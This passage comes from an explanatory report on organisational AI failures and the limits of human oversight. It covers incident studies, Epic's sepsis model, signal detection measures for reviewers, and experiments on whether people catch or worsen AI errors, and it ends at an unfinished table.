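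Other large studies addressed different questions. Gao and colleagues, who compared developers' worries with 874 incidents, counted something as an AI failure only if an AI component behaved in an unintended, incorrect or unsafe way. That definition was reasonable for a study of what developers should guard against, but under it a system like Ofqual's, which did what its designers intended, could harm thousands of students without counting as an AI failure. Their sample cannot show how often organisations are at fault, because they chose it by looking for faults in the AI component.

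Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three incident repositories and used a language model to extract the responses reported in one news article per entry. They could classify 6,893 entries, and more than three-quarters of those included at least one type of response missing from an earlier MIT list, such as a legal penalty, a restriction on the system or a denial that anything was wrong.

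A company's remedy, such as retraining the model or adding an approval rule, can hint at whether it blames the model or its own procedures. But it may choose the remedy that is cheapest or attracts the best press coverage. Popchanovska and colleagues also recorded only what the articles reported, so they counted announced reforms even if the company never carried them out.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the most recent overview, explains why the records are so hard to combine. The AI Incident Database hosts several coding schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Official incident reporting forms also cover causes in different ways. On the European Commission's form, the person reporting describes what went wrong with the system and the likely cause. On the OECD's, they can distinguish a direct cause from a contributing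 factor and choose from options such as overreliance, misuse and human error. An insurer could honestly describe the same rejected claim as a data fault on the Commission's form and as overreliance on the OECD's.

Sidhu and colleagues add that an investigator needs to know how a company approved the system, who oversaw it and how staff could escalate a concern. News articles seldom include any of this. They also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, although other dangerous industries have such systems. When an overseer stops a bad system in time, public records usually don't show it, so nobody can compare the cases where oversight worked with those where it failed.

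Companies have better records of their own. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used Microsoft's internal records and found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues. This doesn't show who caused the incidents, but a company that records who reported an incident could also record who had the power to act on it.

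### What project-failure figures measure

People who blame organisations often quote a different statistic, the share of AI projects that fail. In these figures, failure usually means that a company abandoned a project or made no money from it.

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. The cause it puts first is miscommunication about what problem the project should solve. This matches what happened at Weave, where finance and store managers wanted different things from the same staffing tool. The other causes it gives are poor data, too little investment in infrastructure, technology that is not yet good enough, and engineers who pursue the wrong things.

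However, the interviewees were the people who build the models, and they may find it easier to see their managers' mistakes than their own. Interviews with executives might have produced a different order. The study is also well known for the claim that about 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other technology projects. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* makes clear that this figure comes from earlier research that RAND cites. RAND's own 65 interviews were about why projects fail, so they could not have measured how often they do.

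In July 2025, *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), reported the even bleaker finding that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Technology shares fell sharply that week, as Kahn (2025) describes in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*.

The figure is based on tools that companies buy or build for specific tasks. In the sample, 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully implemented one. The other 95% includes the 40% that never evaluated a tool and another 40% that evaluated one but never piloted it. Among organisations that ran a pilot, 5 of every 20 succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%. General-purpose chatbots did much better, as 50% of organisations piloted them and 40% implemented them.

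The 5% figure may represent only two or three organisations, because Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52. They warn that sample sizes vary and that the figures are only "directionally accurate". They also define success in two ways. Beside the chart, success means that users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, while in the appendix it means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable results. They looked for a return six months after the pilot, and acknowledge that this may be too soon for a complex system.

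Their explanation of the failures is no firmer. They write that model quality does not seem to explain who succeeds. Yet when they asked people to rate the barriers to wider use, concern about the quality of the model's output came second, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. They call the core problem a "learning gap", meaning that the tools do not remember feedback or adapt to their users, which is largely a limitation of the product. But in a later chapter they say that the dominant barrier is organisational design, so the document could be cited in support of either side of the argument.

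NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents that remember and adapt, the kind the report recommends. Kahn saw no sign that this interest had skewed the results.

These studies can help a company decide which projects to start, but they do not measure harm. A hospital tool that reaches production but misses most of the patients it should find could count as a successful deployment.

### The argument that many systems do not work

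A socio-technical account of AI failures has to address a simple alternative explanation, that many AI systems perform their tasks poorly. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case for this in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They argue that AI policy debates usually assume that a system works and ask whether its use is fair, transparent or accountable. Many systems in use do not do what their makers claim, so these debates skip the most basic question of whether the system works.

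Raji, Kumar and colleagues group the failures by how they arise. Some systems are given impossible tasks, such as predicting criminality from a face. Others are badly designed or built. Some pass their tests but fail in use, on unfamiliar data or under attack. Others never had the abilities that the seller advertised.

This argument challenges the case for human oversight. If a system's outputs are unrelated to the truth, the reviewer is responsible for every correct decision, and the organisation would do better to switch the system off and keep the reviewer. Adding a reviewer may even do harm by lending credibility to a product that should never have been sold. A vendor whose product fails also has an incentive to say that the customer misused it.

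In several cases that look organisational, the most direct description of the problem is that the system did not work. Robodebt calculated fortnightly earnings from totals that did not contain that information. Uber's software could not predict the path of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The chatbot prototype that Suksakul and colleagues describe gave answers that support staff would not have given.

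But somebody chose the impossible task, approved the launch and wrote the advertisement. Saying that a system did not work does not explain why an organisation bought it, why nobody tested it, or why it stayed in use after people complained. Raji had earlier helped to design the SMACTR audit, and Andrew Selbst, one of her three co-authors on the paper, had helped to name the five abstraction traps, so both think that a model's surroundings matter. They argue that an organisation should demand evidence that a system works before it spends money on people to watch it.

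Like the incident studies, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* draws on reported failures, so it can show that broken systems are a widespread problem but not what share of all failures they cause.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt antibiotics improve a patient's chances of survival. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

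A study of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63. This means that, given one random patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model would score the sepsis patient higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

A hospital also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. At the threshold that Michigan used, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

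| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, but it caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. About seven out of eight alerts were false. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it identified. The model flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated in time in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (7%).

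These numbers support the diagnosis of a model defect. Even if nurses and doctors had had unlimited time, complete authority and perfect judgement, and had investigated every alert, the alerts would have led them to 843 cases. Staff would have had to notice the other 1,709 without the model's help. A lower threshold would have caught more of these but produced even more false alarms, and with an AUC of 0.63, no threshold gives a good balance between the two.

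Epic replied that the study had not allowed for the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. If this is right, a hospital that skipped the tuning was partly responsible, but so was Epic, because it had sold a product whose accuracy depended on technical work that some customers may not have known about. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals first train it on their own patients' data, according to the health news site STAT.

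Later research found a more basic weakness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on about 77,000 patients at the same university. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. The model was close to useless as an early warning, and appeared to be picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

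That is a defect in the model, and human decisions contributed to it. The developers chose what counted as sepsis and when to measure success, and they let the model use information such as antibiotic orders, which doctors write when they already suspect an infection. Hospitals then adopted the model without independent evidence that it worked on their patients. A silent evaluation of the kind described in CHAI's guide could have exposed the problem at any of these hospitals before staff received any alerts.

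There is also evidence that how a hospital uses the model matters. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in a Cleveland hospital's emergency department. For half of about 600 patients, a warning from Epic's model went to the emergency staff and a pharmacist, who could help get the antibiotics ready. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and they spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks.

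The Cleveland trial shows that a hospital can get some benefit from a mediocre model if each warning reaches somebody who can act on it. It does not show that the model itself is good, because the pharmacist may have made more difference than the score, and patients arriving at an emergency department differ from those already on a ward. To separate the pharmacist's effect from the score's, the hospital would have needed a third group whose pharmacist received warnings from a better model or a simple checklist.

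Improving the model and improving the way the organisation used it would therefore both have helped. At Michigan, better responses to alerts could not have helped in the 1,709 cases with no alert, so the strongest organisational remedy was to test the model before adopting it and reject it if it failed. The hospital's managers had the authority to do this long before any doctor saw a score.

### Do stronger models change the balance?

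Most of these studies concern systems from before 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. This should mean fewer failures that begin with a wrong output, but organisational failures will not necessarily become rarer.

In an invented example, a company's AI systems cause 100 harms a year. Sixty begin with a wrong output. The other 40 happen even though the output is correct, perhaps because staff use it for the wrong purpose or because the policy behind it is unfair. The company then adopts a new model that makes half as many mistakes, so the 60 become 30 while the 40 stay the same. Wrong outputs now account for 43% of the harms instead of 60%, so the organisation looks more at fault than before, although it has not changed and total harms have fallen to 70. If the company doubles its use of the model because it is better, the totals become 60 and 80, or 140 harms a year, which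 is more than the old model caused.

The balance could also shift the other way. A company that trusts a stronger model may stop reviewing its work, or give it more difficult tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot. Investigators would then find more cases where a wrong output went straight to a customer and caused harm. They might blame the model because no reviewer was involved, even though managers chose to remove the reviewer.

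Performance also varies widely between models and tasks, even though it has improved on average. Stanford HAI reports that on one test of summarising documents, the share of summaries containing false information ranged from 1.8% to 5.4% across 15 leading models. On a test of factual knowledge that rewards "I don't know" responses, the rate of false answers ranged from 22% to 94% across 26 models. The tests measure different things, and newer models may do better. A company that chooses a model using only the summarising results could get far more false answers than it expects when customers ask factual questions.

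Some failures of recent AI systems come from a decision to change them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler, shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. According to Stanford HAI, the company called this a failure of content controls, while critics said that weakening the filters had made the harm predictable. A more capable model with the same relaxed filters might have been just as offensive.

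None of the incident studies compares causes before and after 2025 in a way that separates the effect of better models from that of wider use. The only safe prediction is that the mix of causes will keep changing, so percentages from older incidents may not apply to the systems organisations are buying now.

### What share can anyone state?

No published figure shows what percentage of AI failures are socio-technical, and the evidence is too weak for a responsible estimate. In the best available count, Li and colleagues attributed most of 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents to use-related problems. That does not show that most failures inside organisations come from poor oversight.

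The claim that AI failures in organisations are often socio-technical is defensible if "often" means many times, in different countries and industries, and with serious consequences. Official inquiries, incident records and the history of the sepsis model all support this. Nobody has shown that most AI failures are socio-technical, or that most are model defects, because the studies behind both claims begin with failures that somebody happened to report.

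The question is hard to answer partly because it seems to call for one percentage, but the answer requires two. One is the share of failures that a realistic change to the organisation would have prevented, and the other is the share that a realistic change to the model would have prevented. These shares can overlap, like the insurer's two fixes, so they may add up to more than 100%.

Researchers could measure how often the organisation is at fault, and how often the model is, without an enormous study. They would need a random sample of failures and near misses from organisations willing to open their records, and independent investigators to judge what a change to the organisation or to the model would have achieved in each case. About 100 cases would put each share within roughly 10 percentage points, and about 385 would put it within 5, though only for the kinds of organisation that took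 part. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but for nearly all of them the public record does not show who could have stopped the system, what they knew or when they knew it.

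## Can human reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

Experiments show better than public records whether reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes, because researchers know which outputs are wrong and can count how many the reviewers find. Reviewers usually find some mistakes but also reject correct outputs. When the system is more accurate than they are, their changes often make the final decisions worse.

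### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people pick out a signal, such as a faint tone, from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight, where the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output.

A reviewer's hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that she challenges. Her false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that she challenges.

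The theory assumes that faulty outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but that the two groups overlap. The reviewer challenges any output that looks more suspicious than her threshold. Her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is her ability to tell the two groups apart. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the two rates:

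d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, shares above 0.5 give positive numbers and shares below 0.5 give negative ones. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell faulty outputs from correct ones.

Suppose a reviewer at the insurer catches 70% of the model's faulty decisions and wrongly challenges 10% of its correct ones. Her d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. A more suspicious colleague catches 90% of the faulty decisions but wrongly challenges 30% of the correct ones. His d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52), also about 1.8. He has a lower threshold for challenging a decision, but he is no better than she is at telling faulty decisions from correct ones. A manager who counted only the errors each reviewer caught would wrongly conclude that he was more skilled.

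Telling reviewers to be more careful may therefore just make them challenge more outputs, whether right or wrong. To raise d′, an organisation has to improve reviewers' skill or the information they have. Gaube and colleagues make this a precondition of successful monitoring, because overseers can respond only to cues they can detect. The Dutch official who received unexplained risk scores had almost none.

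An organisation can measure both rates by giving reviewers a test that contains known errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a reviewer can catch every error in a short test, which gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors in the test, so a reviewer who catches all five errors gets a hit rate of 5.5/6, or about 92%. Several tests give a better estimate than one.

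### Why good systems are harder to check

The same reviewer can look competent or hopeless depending on how often the system is wrong. This table shows what happens if she checks 1,000 decisions with her original threshold:

| | 2% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 20 | 100 |
| Faulty decisions she catches | 14 | 70 |
| Correct decisions she challenges | 98 | 90 |
| Share of her challenges that are right | 14 of 112 (1 in 8) | 70 of 160 (44%) |

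Her ability is the same in both columns. But with the more accurate model, seven out of eight of her challenges are mistaken, because so many more of the decisions she reviews are correct. Managers who see this record might stop taking her challenges seriously, and she might stop making them.

Up to a point, she would be right to challenge less. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the threshold that produces the best results on average. In a simplified form that leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, the reviewer should challenge an output if the evidence she sees is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a correct one, where:

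β = (correct outputs ÷ faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose that missing an error costs the insurer ten times as much as a false alarm. With 10% of decisions faulty, β is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. With 2% faulty, it is 49 × 0.1 = 4.9, so she should demand much stronger evidence before flagging a decision. If her d′ stays at 1.8 and both groups follow bell curves, at the best threshold she would catch about 83% of the errors in the first case but only 51% in the second.

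A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of errors without having become lazy. Fewer errors get past her in total, about 10 instead of 17 per 1,000 decisions. But a company that advertises human review of every decision should know that even a sensible reviewer may miss half of a good model's errors.

This calculation assumes that her ability stays the same, but it may not. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers leave the operator to watch the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and diagnosing the fault requires knowledge, but Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use. Experienced operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few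 actions, whereas inexperienced ones overshoot and have to keep correcting. An experienced operator who only monitors an automated process can become like an inexperienced one, and then have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

Reviewers of AI outputs face a similar problem. Someone who checks 100 decisions a day sees ten errors a day if 10% are faulty, but only one every ten working days if 0.1% are, which gives her little chance to learn what the model's mistakes look like. Bainbridge was writing about control rooms, so her argument applies best to organisations that hand over all their routine work to AI. A claims reviewer who still decides some cases from scratch gets regular practice at judging claims, though not at spotting the model's particular errors.

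### When overriding makes decisions worse

A false alarm wastes time if a challenge only leads to a second look, but it creates a new error if the challenge reverses the decision. If 2% of the 1,000 decisions were faulty, our reviewer's reversals would correct 14 errors and introduce 98, raising the total from 20 to 104. If 10% were faulty, the total would rise from 100 to 120. Her reversals would improve accuracy only if the model was wrong in more than F ÷ (F + H) of cases, which for her is 12.5%.

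The harm each error causes matters as well as overall accuracy. If wrongly rejecting a valid claim does ten times the damage of wrongly paying an invalid one, an insurer might reasonably accept several bad payments to prevent one bad rejection. It should make that choice openly, because a reviewer who thinks her job is to maximise accuracy will set a different threshold for rejecting claims from one who thinks it is to protect customers.

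*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to 2023, that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

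One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help, without having to work harder or follow a stricter rule. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

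Most of these experiments predate the wide use of generative AI, so the same researchers repeated their analysis. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data. By 26 October 2026, they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Hardly any of the studies were in the earlier set, but the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35).

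The second figure is less certain than the size of the collection suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step and used another AI agent for larger checks. They also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the earlier analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. Both newer findings are exploratory, since the studies that used explanations may have differed in other ways.

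Neither analysis directly tests oversight, because many participants were using AI to do a task, such as writing, rather than overseeing it. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also hard to act on, because an organisation has to know beforehand whether the human or the AI will be better on its own cases. But the results undermine the common assumption that giving a human the final decision can only make decisions safer. If a system is clearly more accurate than its reviewers, an organisation needs a specific reason to let them reverse the system's routine decisions, such as information the system lacks or a type of error that is especially harmful.

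### A biased adviser and a fair one

Discrimination is often given as such a reason. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict these results from the applicants' personal details. The "generic" models, which could use gender and nationality, favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models could not use either detail.

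In summer 2023, 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in the same countries each chose between two applicants in 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants had done.

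The reviewers followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

That conclusion is sound, but the professionals took little notice of either model, which left little room for the rates to differ. The equal rates therefore do not show that they blindly trusted a biased model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, calls this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard advice from a computer.

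The advice still had some influence. The generic model made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women, and the fair model reduced that preference. The report is inconsistent about how the generic model affected gender bias. Its summary describes a new bias against women, but its detailed results describe only a smaller bias against men. German professionals who preferred German applicants still did so with the fair model, even though nationality had been removed from it.

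Overriding the models also led to worse results. Lenders with the generic model got back an average of 110 units for every 100 they lent, and would have got 120 if they had always followed its advice. Hiring professionals chose people who completed 60 sums, while the generic model recommended people who completed 65. Professionals without AI did no better than chance. The models' advantage may be smaller in practice, though, because the researchers trained them on the same group of applicants and kept no separate test set.

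Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A company that wants to know how its reviewers treat a system should therefore look at their decisions, because their answers to a questionnaire could easily be misleading. The 13 participants who were interviewed tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. An experiment with anonymous profiles and sums can't reproduce a real hiring process, but many real reviewers, like the participants, get no feedback.

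### Recruiters in Denmark

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from real recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The study analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Jobindex has a database of over 180,000 CVs, and its recruiters contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has shown them 100 candidates for each job, which they can examine or ignore before they search for themselves.

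They measured gender balance by dividing a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means equal chances and anything lower means that women were less likely to be selected:

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.85 |

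In the last group, the candidates recruiters picked from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they then found through their own searches had a ratio of 0.88. So recruiters corrected some of the system's bias when they chose from its list, but the most balanced choices came from their own searches.

Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often according to how difficult the job seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect the kinds of job involved. The AI's lists were slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters looked at them (0.71) than for all jobs (0.70). Kaya and Bogers also had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. A ratio near 1 does not show that recruiters chose the best candidates or that any candidates were hired.

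Two differences might explain why oversight worked better at Jobindex than in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so any preference they have for men or women is less able to affect their choices. Its recruiters can also look for candidates the system missed, while the professionals in the experiment had to choose one of two people. A reviewer who sees only the candidates a system selected cannot notice who it left out. Neither study tested these explanations, but both features are cheap enough for other employers to try.

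### Judges and risk scores

Courts offer some of the best field evidence, because many American judges receive a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research. Most of the tools are older statistical formulas, not modern machine learning, and they are only moderately accurate. One review of six pretrial tools found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

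In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges who saw a risk score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had modest effects at most.

It is harder to establish whether judges' overrides help, because a court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have offended if released. Researchers can count the people judges wrongly released, but they have to estimate how many people judges wrongly jailed. One well-known study, which relied on cases being randomly assigned to strict and lenient judges, found that judges released defendants with an estimated 75% risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. In its simulations, following an algorithm could have cut the crime rate by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%.

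Other research is less favourable to the algorithms. An analysis of one widely used score found that it made more mistakes than judges alone and would have led to unnecessary cash bail. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm. They were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor indicator of risk.

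In signal detection terms, the better judges had a useful cue that the algorithm lacked, while the others responded to noise. A court could tell judges which details have improved past overrides. Without records of how overrides turn out, it can't tell the two groups apart. Discretion can also introduce bias. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommended sentence tended to give Black defendants longer ones.

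### Do reviewers trust AI too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence fell over time. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment ignored more advice than they should have. These findings suggest that automation bias, accepting an output without enough checking, may not be the main danger of human review.

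Whether a study finds automation bias may depend partly on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. The few that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found none had used experts on tasks from their own field.

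The survey is too small to show whether expertise or realism makes the difference, and it does not prove that experts are safe. Real jobs have time pressure too, and after a year of good outputs an expert may check less carefully than she did in a one-hour experiment. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that the design of an AI tool can shift a user's threshold even if overall accuracy stays the same, and that expertise did not protect people from this effect.

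Doing more research does not always help reviewers catch errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to judge answers from GPT-4, a model from 2023, after telling them it was right most of the time. When participants could look things up online, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. They may have searched for evidence that the answer was right and found something that seemed to support it.

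In another experiment, some of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. The arguments may have made people more willing to disagree with the model without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes and often argue more persuasively, so reviewers without knowledge of their own may now find errors harder to catch.

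### Can oversight legitimise a bad system?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a legal requirement for human review could do harm if reviewers often fail. Many laws let governments use algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the final decision, which legislators assume will protect the public. If people cannot provide the oversight the law expects, Green argues, the policy reduces scrutiny of a flawed algorithm without fixing it. The agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person made the decision.

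It can be very hard to show that such a reviewer has failed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that selects people for job interviews, using minimum selection rates for minority groups that its developer chose. If the deployer defines fairness differently, there is no agreed right answer against which to measure the reviewer's decisions, so the hit rate and false alarm rate are undefined. The paper concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove automation bias. An agency could therefore cite its reviewer for years before anyone could show that the review was ineffective.

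Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable, since they may lack competence or have harmful incentives, but proposes designing oversight to account for this. He compares it to democracy, where elections, divided powers and court review mean that people don't have to rely on finding trustworthy politicians. These checks are based on distrust, yet they are part of what makes it reasonable to trust the government. Laux's principles for oversight include justification, limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and transparency.

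Like Laux, Green favours institutional checks, and would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Green sees the weakness of human reviewers as a reason to question whether an agency should use the algorithm at all, while Laux focuses on organising review so that it depends less on any one person.

The insurer's figures show how much organisation could matter. Suppose a second reviewer looks at every decision the first one challenges, and the insurer reverses it only if both agree. Suppose also that each catches 70% of errors, raises false alarms 10% of the time, and judges independently. Together they catch 49% of the errors but wrongly reverse only 1% of the correct decisions:

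| Errors left per 1,000 decisions | 2% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 100 |
| One reviewer can reverse a decision | 104 | 120 |
| Two reviewers must agree | 20 | 60 |

With 10% of decisions faulty, the second reviewer turns a harmful check into a useful one, and she reviews only 160 of the 1,000 decisions. With 2% faulty, the two reviewers correct about ten errors and create about ten others, which would be worthwhile only if the corrected errors were more serious. This supports Laux's view that good design can make flawed oversight work, but also Green's view that an organisation needs evidence that the oversight works before relying on it.

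The table probably overstates how well the pair would perform, because two people with the same training and the same screen will tend to make the same mistakes. Laux's article proposes its principles but does not test them. The insurer could run its own test by giving both reviewers the same set of decisions with known errors and counting the errors they both miss.

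## What gives an overseer the power to intervene?

After an overseer spots a faulty output, someone still has to correct it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She needs causal power, so that her action makes a real difference. She needs self-control, which includes staying attentive and carrying out what she decides. She also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

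Suppose the insurer's model rejects a valid claim for storm damage, which then goes to a reviewer. If she lacks knowledge, she sees a score and the word "rejected" but cannot tell that the model misread the policy. If she lacks causal power, she presses "reverse" but the payment still isn't released. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. If she lacks self-control, perhaps because she is in the last hour of a double shift, she reads the file without taking it in. If she lacks fitting intentions, she notices the error but lets it stand because her bonus depends on keeping payments low. Training might help with the first problem, but it would not repair the button, shorten the shift or change the bonus.

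Real overseers have lacked each of these. The Dutch official who received unexplained risk scores lacked knowledge, and the Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides lacked causal power. Uber's operator in Tempe had a job dull enough to wear down most people's attention, though she also chose to stream a television show. The EDPS cites Robodebt as an example of unsuitable intentions, where targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. This is a poor example because the scheme had removed staff from most cases, so better intentions would have made little difference.

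On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A company that withholds any of them therefore cannot fairly blame the overseer, as happens in a "moral crumple zone". In a drone oversight experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. This finding concerns how powerless overseers feel and does not show how many crashes a meaningful choice would prevent.

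The four conditions have a weakness as an explanation of failure. They require "sufficient" knowledge and a "sufficient" causal connection, terms that Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because different jobs require different amounts. If an overseer misses an error, anyone can say afterwards that her knowledge was insufficient. The conditions are more useful before a failure, when an organisation can still check whether the overseer's controls work.

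### Three kinds of oversight for one brain scan

One person can rarely meet all four conditions for every kind of error, so Gaube and colleagues divide the work. Their task layer contains the job itself, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. An oversight layer surrounds it, with its own staff, tools and rules for monitoring the task and intervening in it.

The oversight layer consists of real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts.

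Their head-scan example shows the difference. The AI tool moves suspicious scans up the queue, highlights regions that may be bleeding and gives a probability. The three kinds of overseer see different evidence and have different powers:

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
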